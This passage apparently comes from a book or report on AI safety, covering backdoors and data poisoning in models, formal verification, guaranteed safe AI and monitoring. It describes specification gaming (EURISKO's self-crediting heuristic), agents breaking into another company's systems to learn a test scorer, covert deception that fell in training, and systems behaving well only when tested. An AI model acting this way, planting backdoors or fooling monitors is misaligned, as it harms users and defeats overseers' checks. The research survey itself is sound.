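*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as a change in a model's output that reverses within a short distance as one feature rises and the others stay fixed. For example, a university's model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept an otherwise identical one with 8.65. This is much harder to justify than a single cut-off. Many decisions should change abruptly somewhere, even though two applicants with almost the same grade can then get different results.

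Boosted trees can produce glitches because the model adds up the outputs of many separate trees. Suppose one tree adds 1 to the score for grades above 8.62 and another subtracts 1 for grades above 8.68. If the model accepts applicants with a total score above zero, it accepts only those with grades between 8.62 and 8.68, although neither tree has a glitch on its own.

The magnitude of a glitch is the smaller of its two changes in output divided by the distance between its outer points. If the output goes from 0 to 1 and back within 0.1 of a grade, the magnitude is 1/0.1 = 10. When a model's output can't change faster than *L* per unit of input, no glitch's magnitude can exceed *L*/2, because the middle point is at most half the total distance from the nearer outer point. A tree's output jumps, so it has no finite *L*.

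Chandra and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict from cell images whether a breast lump was malignant. The predicted risk should generally rise with the number of concave points in the cells' outlines. Within one tiny range of that number, the predicted risk fell sharply and then rose again, and three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. The researchers found such glitches in almost every published model they examined. For most models with up to 1,000 trees of up to eight levels each, their program for finding glitches finished within about an hour and a half.

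Some boosted-tree software lets the developer require that the output never fall as a chosen feature rises. This prevents spurious drops in the output, but it is appropriate only when the true relationship runs in one direction.

### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

An attacker who can influence the training data can change the model itself. As the soft-margin example showed, a single altered data point can turn a support vector machine's boundary. In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov trained support vector machines on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, then added one image to the training data designed to cause as many errors as possible. The error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%.

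A larger training set doesn't necessarily make poisoning harder. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor made the models write gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents.

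A backdoor planted by poisoning can leave the error rate on ordinary inputs unchanged, so testing may not expose it. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can create backdoors that no efficient test can detect. One construction uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature made with the developer's secret key, and its answer differs from the honest model's only if it finds one. Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

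Anyone who could read that model's code would see the signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who inspects the weights, but it applies to simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random weights that training doesn't change. The developer gives these weights slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves few features. Detecting the extra variance is a form of principal component analysis for which researchers know of no efficient method. The proof doesn't cover deep networks in which training changes every layer. In 2024, Goldwasser and others also showed that, for some simple tasks, a defender can remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it.

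The US programme on backdoors also found, according to Reese and colleagues, that models often develop "natural" trojans without any attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger, so it is not always clear whether a suspicious model was sabotaged or just badly trained. Detection methods that worked for images often failed for text. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for language models, where a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They recommend combining several safeguards, including checking where data and models come from and monitoring models during use.

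### What makes a proof easy or hard

A failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might succeed. Proving that no attack can succeed is harder for some types of model than for others.

A linear model's score can change by at most *ε* × Σᵢ |*wᵢ*|. If the current score is larger than that, no allowed change to the input can flip the answer.

A single decision tree is almost as easy. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. To prove that no input in another box gets a certain class, a program checks that this box overlaps no leaf with that class. For 1,000 leaves and 50 features, this takes at most 100,000 comparisons.

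An ensemble's output depends on which leaf an input reaches in each tree. With 500 trees of 30 leaves each, there are more than 10⁷³⁸ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because their boxes don't overlap, but in 2016 Alex Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is still NP-complete. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as an ensemble. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". A tree with three levels can output 1 if one condition holds and 0 if it fails. With one tree for each of *m* conditions, the total can reach *m* only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ensemble would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Chandra and colleagues proved that searching for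 glitches is also NP-complete, even when the trees have only four levels.

Networks of ReLUs are hard to verify for a similar reason, as Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes max(0, *b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit for each condition, the outputs add up to 0 only if every condition holds. The network also needs units that detect inputs between 0 and 1, because setting all three inputs to 0.5 would make the unit output 0 without solving the puzzle. A verifier can easily check any one pattern of on and off units, because the network is then linear, but *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

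These results concern the worst case. Many real models are much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle.

### Proving a property of a two-unit network

The ReLU network for exclusive-or has two hidden units. If *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, then

*h*₁ = max(0, *s*),  *h*₂ = max(0, *s* − 1),  output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

Suppose the specification says that the output must never exceed 1 when both features are between 0 and 1. Bound propagation with branching can prove this as follows:

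1. Calculate limits layer by layer. *s* is between 0 and 2, so *h*₁ is between 0 and 2 and *h*₂ is between 0 and 1.
2. Combine them. The output is at most 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, which is too high to prove the property. This limit is loose because *h*₁ can't be 2 while *h*₂ is 0.
3. Split the problem according to whether *h*₂ is off or on. *h*₁ needs no split, because *s* is never negative.
4. If *h*₂ is off, *s* is at most 1 and the output is *s*, so it is at most 1.
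5. If *h*₂ is on, *s* is at least 1 and the output is *s* − 2(*s* − 1) = 2 − *s*, so it is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input in the square, so the proof is complete. In a larger network, the program keeps splitting cases until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Tighter limits reduce the number of splits. A sloping line is often a better lower limit for a unit than a constant. Here, *h*₂ is at least *α*(*s* − 1) for any *α* between 0 and 1. The output is then at most *s* − 2*α*(*s* − 1), which equals 1 for every *s* when *α* = 1/2, so the property follows without splitting. *α*,*β*-CROWN, a leading verification program, adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent and uses further multipliers (the *β* in its name) to account for its splits.

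### How large a network can a program verify?

Since 2020, researchers have compared such programs in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results presented in Lisbon in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems. *α*,*β*-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks differed widely in size:

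| Task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about which turns to advise |
| Image recognition with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Recognising 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16, an image network from 2014 | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one pixel and all pixels change |

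Organisers and participants chose problems that programs could attempt within minutes, so the 94% doesn't show how many of the properties people care about are within reach. The small transformers, for instance, have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, since proving something about a single pixel in a large network can be easier than doing so for every pixel in a small one.

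Verification programs can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. To catch such errors, the competition includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with known answers. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the result for a case very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

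Developers can make verification easier by training for it, but accuracy suffers. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a program proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks trained to be verifiable on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
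|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

Networks trained without this constraint can exceed 95% on the same photographs. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but it isn't necessarily less robust. If all its unresolved cases were safe, its figure would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the narrower network.

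These methods are still far from working on large language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change very slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. The method depends on a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by experiment. A multiplier of 1.5 had certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong. Tests with a multiplier of 2 found no wrong certificates, which is encouraging but not a proof. A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times as large as GPT-2, and people would want to know much more about it than whether one token stays the same.

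### Average error and worst cases

The margin bounds of statistical learning theory also give mathematical guarantees, but only about average error on new cases from an unchanged distribution. If a model is wrong on 1% of cases, an attacker can submit cases from that 1% every time. Verification covers every input in a specified set, however unlikely, but guarantees nothing outside it. A proof that slightly altered copies of a photograph all get the label "cat" doesn't show that the photograph contains a cat, or that the network will recognise a cat in another photograph.

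Certified accuracy combines proofs with a statistical estimate. Each certificate is a proof about the inputs around one test image, and the percentage of test images with certificates is an estimate for new images of the same kind. After a distribution shift, each proof still holds, but the percentage may no longer apply.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of a model. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the model chooses most often. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if Gaussian noise of width *σ* gives the leading class a probability of at least *p*, no change shorter than

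*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ means the same as in the previous section. For *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, this distance is 0.58. The method works for trees as well as networks, since it only needs their outputs. However, it requires many runs for every input, and the noise reduces accuracy. Because *p* is an estimate from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

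Two programs in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, also offered conformal prediction, which estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV's version scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. These are useful against random disturbances but less so against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

### How safety engineers classify AI techniques

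Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as the emergency stop on a machine. Its standards assume that engineers can trace each requirement through the design to a test. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that two international standards bodies published in 2024, sorts AI technology by how well it fits this approach:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards.
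- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give it the necessary properties.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify a sufficient set of additional methods.

The report also considers how a system uses the AI. At one extreme, the AI makes decisions automatically as part of a safety function. At the other, engineers have separated it from the safety function so that it can't interfere.

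The classes don't correspond to the three paradigms. A small decision tree with well-understood features could plausibly belong in Class I, and a small verified network in Class II. A large language model in direct control of a safety function would be hard to place outside Class III. Engineers can still use such a model if a simpler system limits what it can do. The technical report offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. The same standards bodies have been working on a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers requirements, guidance and examples.

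### Proving the right thing

Robustness is the most common specification in verification because it is easy to write down, but it can be the wrong one. The university's cut-off violates it even when the model is working as intended. Chandra and colleagues checked a published tree ensemble for robustness near 2,200 test points and found 258 violations. In 35 of these, nearby training examples also had different labels, so the change of class was to be expected. In 137, the nearby examples all had the same label, which made the change suspicious. The other 86 had too few nearby examples to judge.

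Specifications about the physical world depend on a model of that world. One problem in the 2026 competition was to prove that a network controlling a small drone would keep it stable. To make the proof manageable, the designers replaced the equations for the drone's movement with a second network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore shows that the controller stabilises the drone as the second network models it. Whether the controller stabilises a real drone depends on how accurate that model is.

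Language is harder still, because no formula defines when two sentences mean the same thing. Another problem in the competition used small classifiers that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers took each question, generated variations with typing errors and different wording, and used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the versions. A verification program can prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box, but a new wording of the question may fall outside it. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the much larger language model that produced the numbers.

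The same limit applies to proposals for provably safe advanced AI. In the pneumonia study, a program could easily have checked the rule "never send a patient with asthma home as low risk", but someone first had to realise the rule was needed.

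## Would advanced AI be safer if it were built on another paradigm?

A wrongly specified goal is a problem in every paradigm. A program that searches for high scores may find a way to score well that its designer never intended. Researchers call this specification gaming, and it is older than deep learning.

### A symbolic program that gamed its own scores

In 1976, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University began work on EURISKO, a symbolic program that learned by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to try generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Some heuristics created and tested new ones, and every heuristic had a "worth" of up to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been.

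*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, describes a new heuristic, H59, whose worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat and his colleagues at first couldn't understand what made it so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The symbolic form may have made the trick easier to diagnose, but didn't prevent it. It also made a safeguard hard to build, because EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code, including any check Lenat added. He eventually moved a small part of the program into protected code that the rest couldn't modify. This remedy doesn't depend on the paradigm, since an engineer can also put a neural agent's scorer where the agent can't modify it.

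In another task, Lenat wanted the program to find loopholes. He used EURISKO to design a fleet for a war game with over a hundred pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and made no difference. The fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Lenat, who had weeded out bad heuristics every morning, claimed 60% of the credit for the first win. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

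Neural agents can go wrong in a similar way. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

The form of the model matters little here because the following calculation applies whether the plans are rules, weights or ship designs. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two vary independently between plans, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then has an average score of about 4.6 but an average true value of only 2.3. With a million plans, the figures are 6.9 and 3.4. A more powerful search finds better plans, but it also overestimates them by more. If a few plans have enormous errors, as those that exploit loopholes do, almost all of the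 top plan's score may be error.

### Putting a proof between the AI and the world

One response is to require a proof that a system's behaviour is acceptable before it acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
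- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For a laboratory that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate sequences to disease, and the specification would set the maximum acceptable risk. The verifier would check each AI-designed sequence before the laboratory made it.

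The main argument for this approach is that tests can't provide enough confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. A self-driving car that fails on average once every million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers developed a deeper theory.

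Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a new paradigm for the AI system itself. An opaque neural network would qualify if the verifier could prove that its outputs were safe. People need to understand the world model rather than the network, and the world model may be much simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro went further and proposed replacing neural networks, or important parts of them, with ordinary software that AI would write together with a proof of its safety. People wouldn't need to understand the software or the proof, because a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code. In 2024, Tegmark and colleagues reported an early step, a program that turned small trained networks into readable code on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. A language model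 does far more than run one short algorithm, so this result is little evidence that the method could replace one.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for hybrids that combine networks with explicit knowledge. In 2023 he and Lenat proposed connecting language models to a system like Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements. Such a system can show each step of its reasoning, and a person who finds a false statement can correct it. But decades of work on Cyc didn't produce a general AI system. Language models could now write the statements much faster than people, although somebody would still have to check them.

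### Can anyone write the specification?

The hardest part of guaranteed safe AI may be defining "safe". Dalrymple and colleagues describe a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

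They suggest several ways to make specifications more manageable. Engineers can write rules by hand for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. For broader properties, a logical formula can use a neural network to decide which physical situations count as, say, "a person is nearby". The formula is precise, but the network interpreting its terms could rely on a shortcut or be misled by an adversarial example.

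The world model is difficult for a similar reason. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They propose instead listing a range of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This can make the system too cautious to be useful. If a pedestrian could step into the road one metre ahead at any moment, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared would be certain to stop in time only below about 13 km/h, even with no reaction delay. To let it drive faster, its designers have to assume that people usually behave sensibly.

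Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the real world is too complex for this approach. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI system that could take control from humanity would need to predict the world well, which suggests that accurate models are possible. Third, every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, but leaves them unstated.

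The third reply is persuasive, because an auditor can challenge an assumption that someone has written down. The second is weaker, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to consider every relevant effect of every permitted action. And if an accurate model exists only inside a neural network, people can't audit it.

The first reply works only if designers know how uncertain their model is. Suppose the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. A system that is provably safe according to the model is then safe in reality for *n* steps with probability of at least

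(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 90% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

### A programme that changed course

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

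In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the programme's plan to pay a team to train specialised AI for its tools. He said general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. He had also come to think it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be selected.

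Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

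Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers have already succeeded there on a smaller scale. An earlier US military programme, HACMS, used formally verified software components, including the core of an operating system, on real machines such as a helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the work needed for a proof grew quickly with the software's size, and Ammann hopes AI can reduce it. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids.

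Under the revised plan, neural networks write programs and proofs, and a small symbolic checker accepts or rejects them. ARIA notes that such a checker is harder to game than ordinary software tests. A program can pass 100 tests by storing 100 answers, but a proof has to cover every case. A program can still exploit gaps in the specification. For example, if the specification requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order but doesn't require the list to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Ammann accepts that trust now depends on specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is to build tools that help people find such gaps.

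The plan also depends on the AI that does the work. Ammann lists as an open question how well alignment methods, which aim to make AI behave as people intend, will keep working as AI becomes more capable. A proof checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy model, but it can't stop the model from suggesting a subtly inadequate specification.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that the danger comes from agency, meaning the pursuit of goals through action. In February 2025, he and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions without goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The proposal draws on statistical learning because the system would weight many theories instead of relying on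 one confident answer.

If *D* is the available data and *T* a theory, the probability of harm from an action *a* is

P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ_T P(*T* | *D*) × P(harm | *a*, *T*)

Suppose three theories have a 90%, 9% and 1% chance of being true, and put the risk of harm from some action at 0.1%, 20% and 90% respectively. The weighted average risk is 2.8%, so a guard that blocks actions above 5% would allow this one. A more cautious guard could use the highest risk predicted by any theory at least a twentieth as probable as the leading one. The second theory would qualify, so the guard would use its 20% estimate and block the action. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues derived bounds on harm from a similar search for cautious but plausible theories, and tried the idea on a small simulated problem.

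Considering every possible theory would take far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a large neural network could instead learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability. More training should bring the samples closer to the correct distribution, but this is a long-run result and can't be used to determine how far a particular network is from the correct answer today. The bounds also fail if the true theory is missing or has too low a probability. Scientist AI would therefore still rely on connectionist learning where its estimates matter most.

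Another objection is that people want AI to act. A company could ask a predictor which action would most probably earn a profit, take that action, and repeat. The combined system would pursue a goal even if the predictor had none. In response, Bengio proposes using the predictor as a guard that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. But someone still has to define harm, and a company can choose not to use the guard.

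Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. As of October 2026, none of the leading AI systems is a Scientist AI, and so far the proposal has much stronger support from mathematics than from working systems.

### Keeping neural networks and improving them

Many safety researchers accept that advanced AI will be connectionist and try to make it easier to understand and control. The practical case for this is strong, because any progress applies to systems people already use, and researchers can measure it on those systems. Neural networks are also unusually easy to inspect for something so poorly understood. Nguyen points out that mathematics and code specify them completely, whereas a physicist's equations only model the material under study. Researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, so the difficulty is making sense of the results.

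Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap could widen as models grow. The previous sections described progress with probes, circuits and steering, but also explanations that later work overturned. Partial understanding is also a risk, because it can make a developer too confident.

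Defenders of this approach can reply that no single method has to be complete. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous outputs and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But if the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, both miss 1 in 200. Two probes trained on the same network's activations could easily share that many errors.

Better training has also produced measurable results. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained models to recall and reason about written rules against deception before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model recognised it was being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem for all behavioural testing, because a deceptive system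 could detect signs of a test and behave well only then.

### Changing the objective instead

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the main mistake is to give a machine a fixed objective. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. On this view, H59 and a neural agent that targets its scorer have the same fault, and changing how either stores knowledge wouldn't fix it.

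A small game that Russell and colleagues published in 2017 shows why uncertainty could help. A machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let *U* be the action's value to the person, which the machine doesn't know. The three choices have expected values of

E[*U*],  0,  E[max(*U*, 0)]

Suppose a machine can take an action, switch itself off, or first ask a person who can switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, the expected value of asking is never lower than that of the other two options. For example, if the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting has an expected value of 2 and switching off has a value of 0. Asking has an expected value of 6, because the person will reject the action if it is harmful. The machine therefore has a reason to let the person switch it off.

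The machine has less reason to ask when the person makes more mistakes or the machine is more confident. In the example, asking is better as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, an error rate above 1% makes acting alone look better. A wrongly confident machine would then ignore a person who could have corrected it.

The choice of model matters because Russell's argument depends on reliable estimates of a machine's uncertainty. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence many networks report approaches certainty on inputs far from their training data, where a machine would most need to ask people for guidance. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system trained with the right objective may still not adopt it as intended. People still have to find out what the system is actually pursuing, and the type of model affects how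 hard that is.

Russell's approach has progressed beyond small games. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build structures in the computer game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they had. People needed significantly fewer actions with its help. The assistant used a neural network to predict people's actions and goals, which supports Russell's claim that the objective can be changed without changing the paradigm. But a person's plan for a Minecraft house is far easier to infer than what they would want from a powerful AI system over many years.

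Deployment decisions also depend little on the paradigm. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong and keeping a simpler backup ready. The backup has to suit the task. For example, switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so the backup should bring the car to a safe stop.

Few of the people behind these proposals treat them as mutually exclusive. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro all co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Bengio is also a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues.

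### Symbols for people rather than machines

In an essay from July 2026, Sun gives a reason why symbolic methods could remain important even if advanced AI uses them little internally. Every model simplifies the world, and Sun argues that explicit reasoning makes up for the information left out. Early computers could store only very simple models, so they had to reason a lot with them. Today's networks keep much more detail and need less explicit reasoning.

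Sun gives the example of a road junction. A human driver can't track every vehicle, so a traffic light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green. Self-driving cars that exchange data might cross safely without a light, but pedestrians, traffic engineers and regulators would still need one because they can't inspect the calculations inside hundreds of cars. However powerful machines become, human memory and attention remain limited, so people still need symbols.

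Sun concludes that verification should concentrate on behaviour people can observe instead of reconstructing a system's internal reasoning. Explanations, in Sun's view, should help people understand and predict a system, even if they leave out most of its computation. Sun adds that laws and safety requirements are also symbolic, so governing AI partly means designing good ways to communicate expectations to machines.

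The argument fits the direction of ARIA's programme, where people read specifications and neural networks carry out most of the tasks. It also fits the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which the rules against deception were written in ordinary language. But a specification protects people only if something enforces it, such as a proof checker that rejects unsafe code. Written rules that a network has only learned to quote offer much less protection.

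Sun's standard for explanations is also too lenient for safety work. The decision tree that imitated a power-grid network was easy to read and often predicted what the network would do, but it relied on different features. Checking whether a system has a hidden dangerous tendency requires an explanation that matches the system's computation. Sun's own principle also implies that when a symbol covers two different situations, no amount of reasoning can recover the difference, and this applies to a safety rule as much as to a traffic light. The essay reports no experiments, so it is better evidence for where symbols could be useful than for how well they would control an advanced system.

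### The abilities nobody else can match

All proposals to replace neural networks face the same practical objection, that deep networks lead in language, images and long computer tasks. A developer who switched would have a less useful product, and competitors would keep using neural networks.

EURISKO illustrates part of the difficulty. To prepare it for the war game, Lenat had to add 146 concepts by hand, from types of weapon to kinds of damage, whereas a language model learns much of what it knows from text. Lenat concluded that programs like EURISKO do best in little-explored fields where they can run their own experiments in simulation. EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics in elementary mathematics, which people had studied for centuries.

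The firmer mathematical foundations of many earlier methods haven't compensated for this difference. The success of deep learning shows that developers can build very capable systems without understanding them, but not that they can make such systems safe without understanding them. Developers can use benchmarks to check quickly whether a model has become more capable, but a rare and catastrophic failure may not appear in any benchmark.

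For now, the objection is decisive against replacing general-purpose networks. ARIA's change of course supports this view, because ARIA founded its programme on mathematical proof and now expects ordinary neural networks to do much of the work. The objection is much weaker against symbolic components with narrow jobs. A firewall or a proof checker doesn't need to understand language, and engineers can specify much of what it should do.

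Cost will influence how widely developers use such components. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a good specification and verifier would be expensive to create but cheap to reuse, whereas developers must repeat thorough testing for every new model. This is plausible for a firewall, whose purpose changes slowly, but less convincing for a general assistant, because each new ability creates new ways to cause harm that the old specification may not cover.

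If researchers built a symbolic system as capable as today's best networks, programs could search its rules for a particular word, and engineers could edit one rule without retraining the rest. But the system might contain billions of rules, many using concepts it had learned for itself, so an auditor would find it about as hard to understand as a network.
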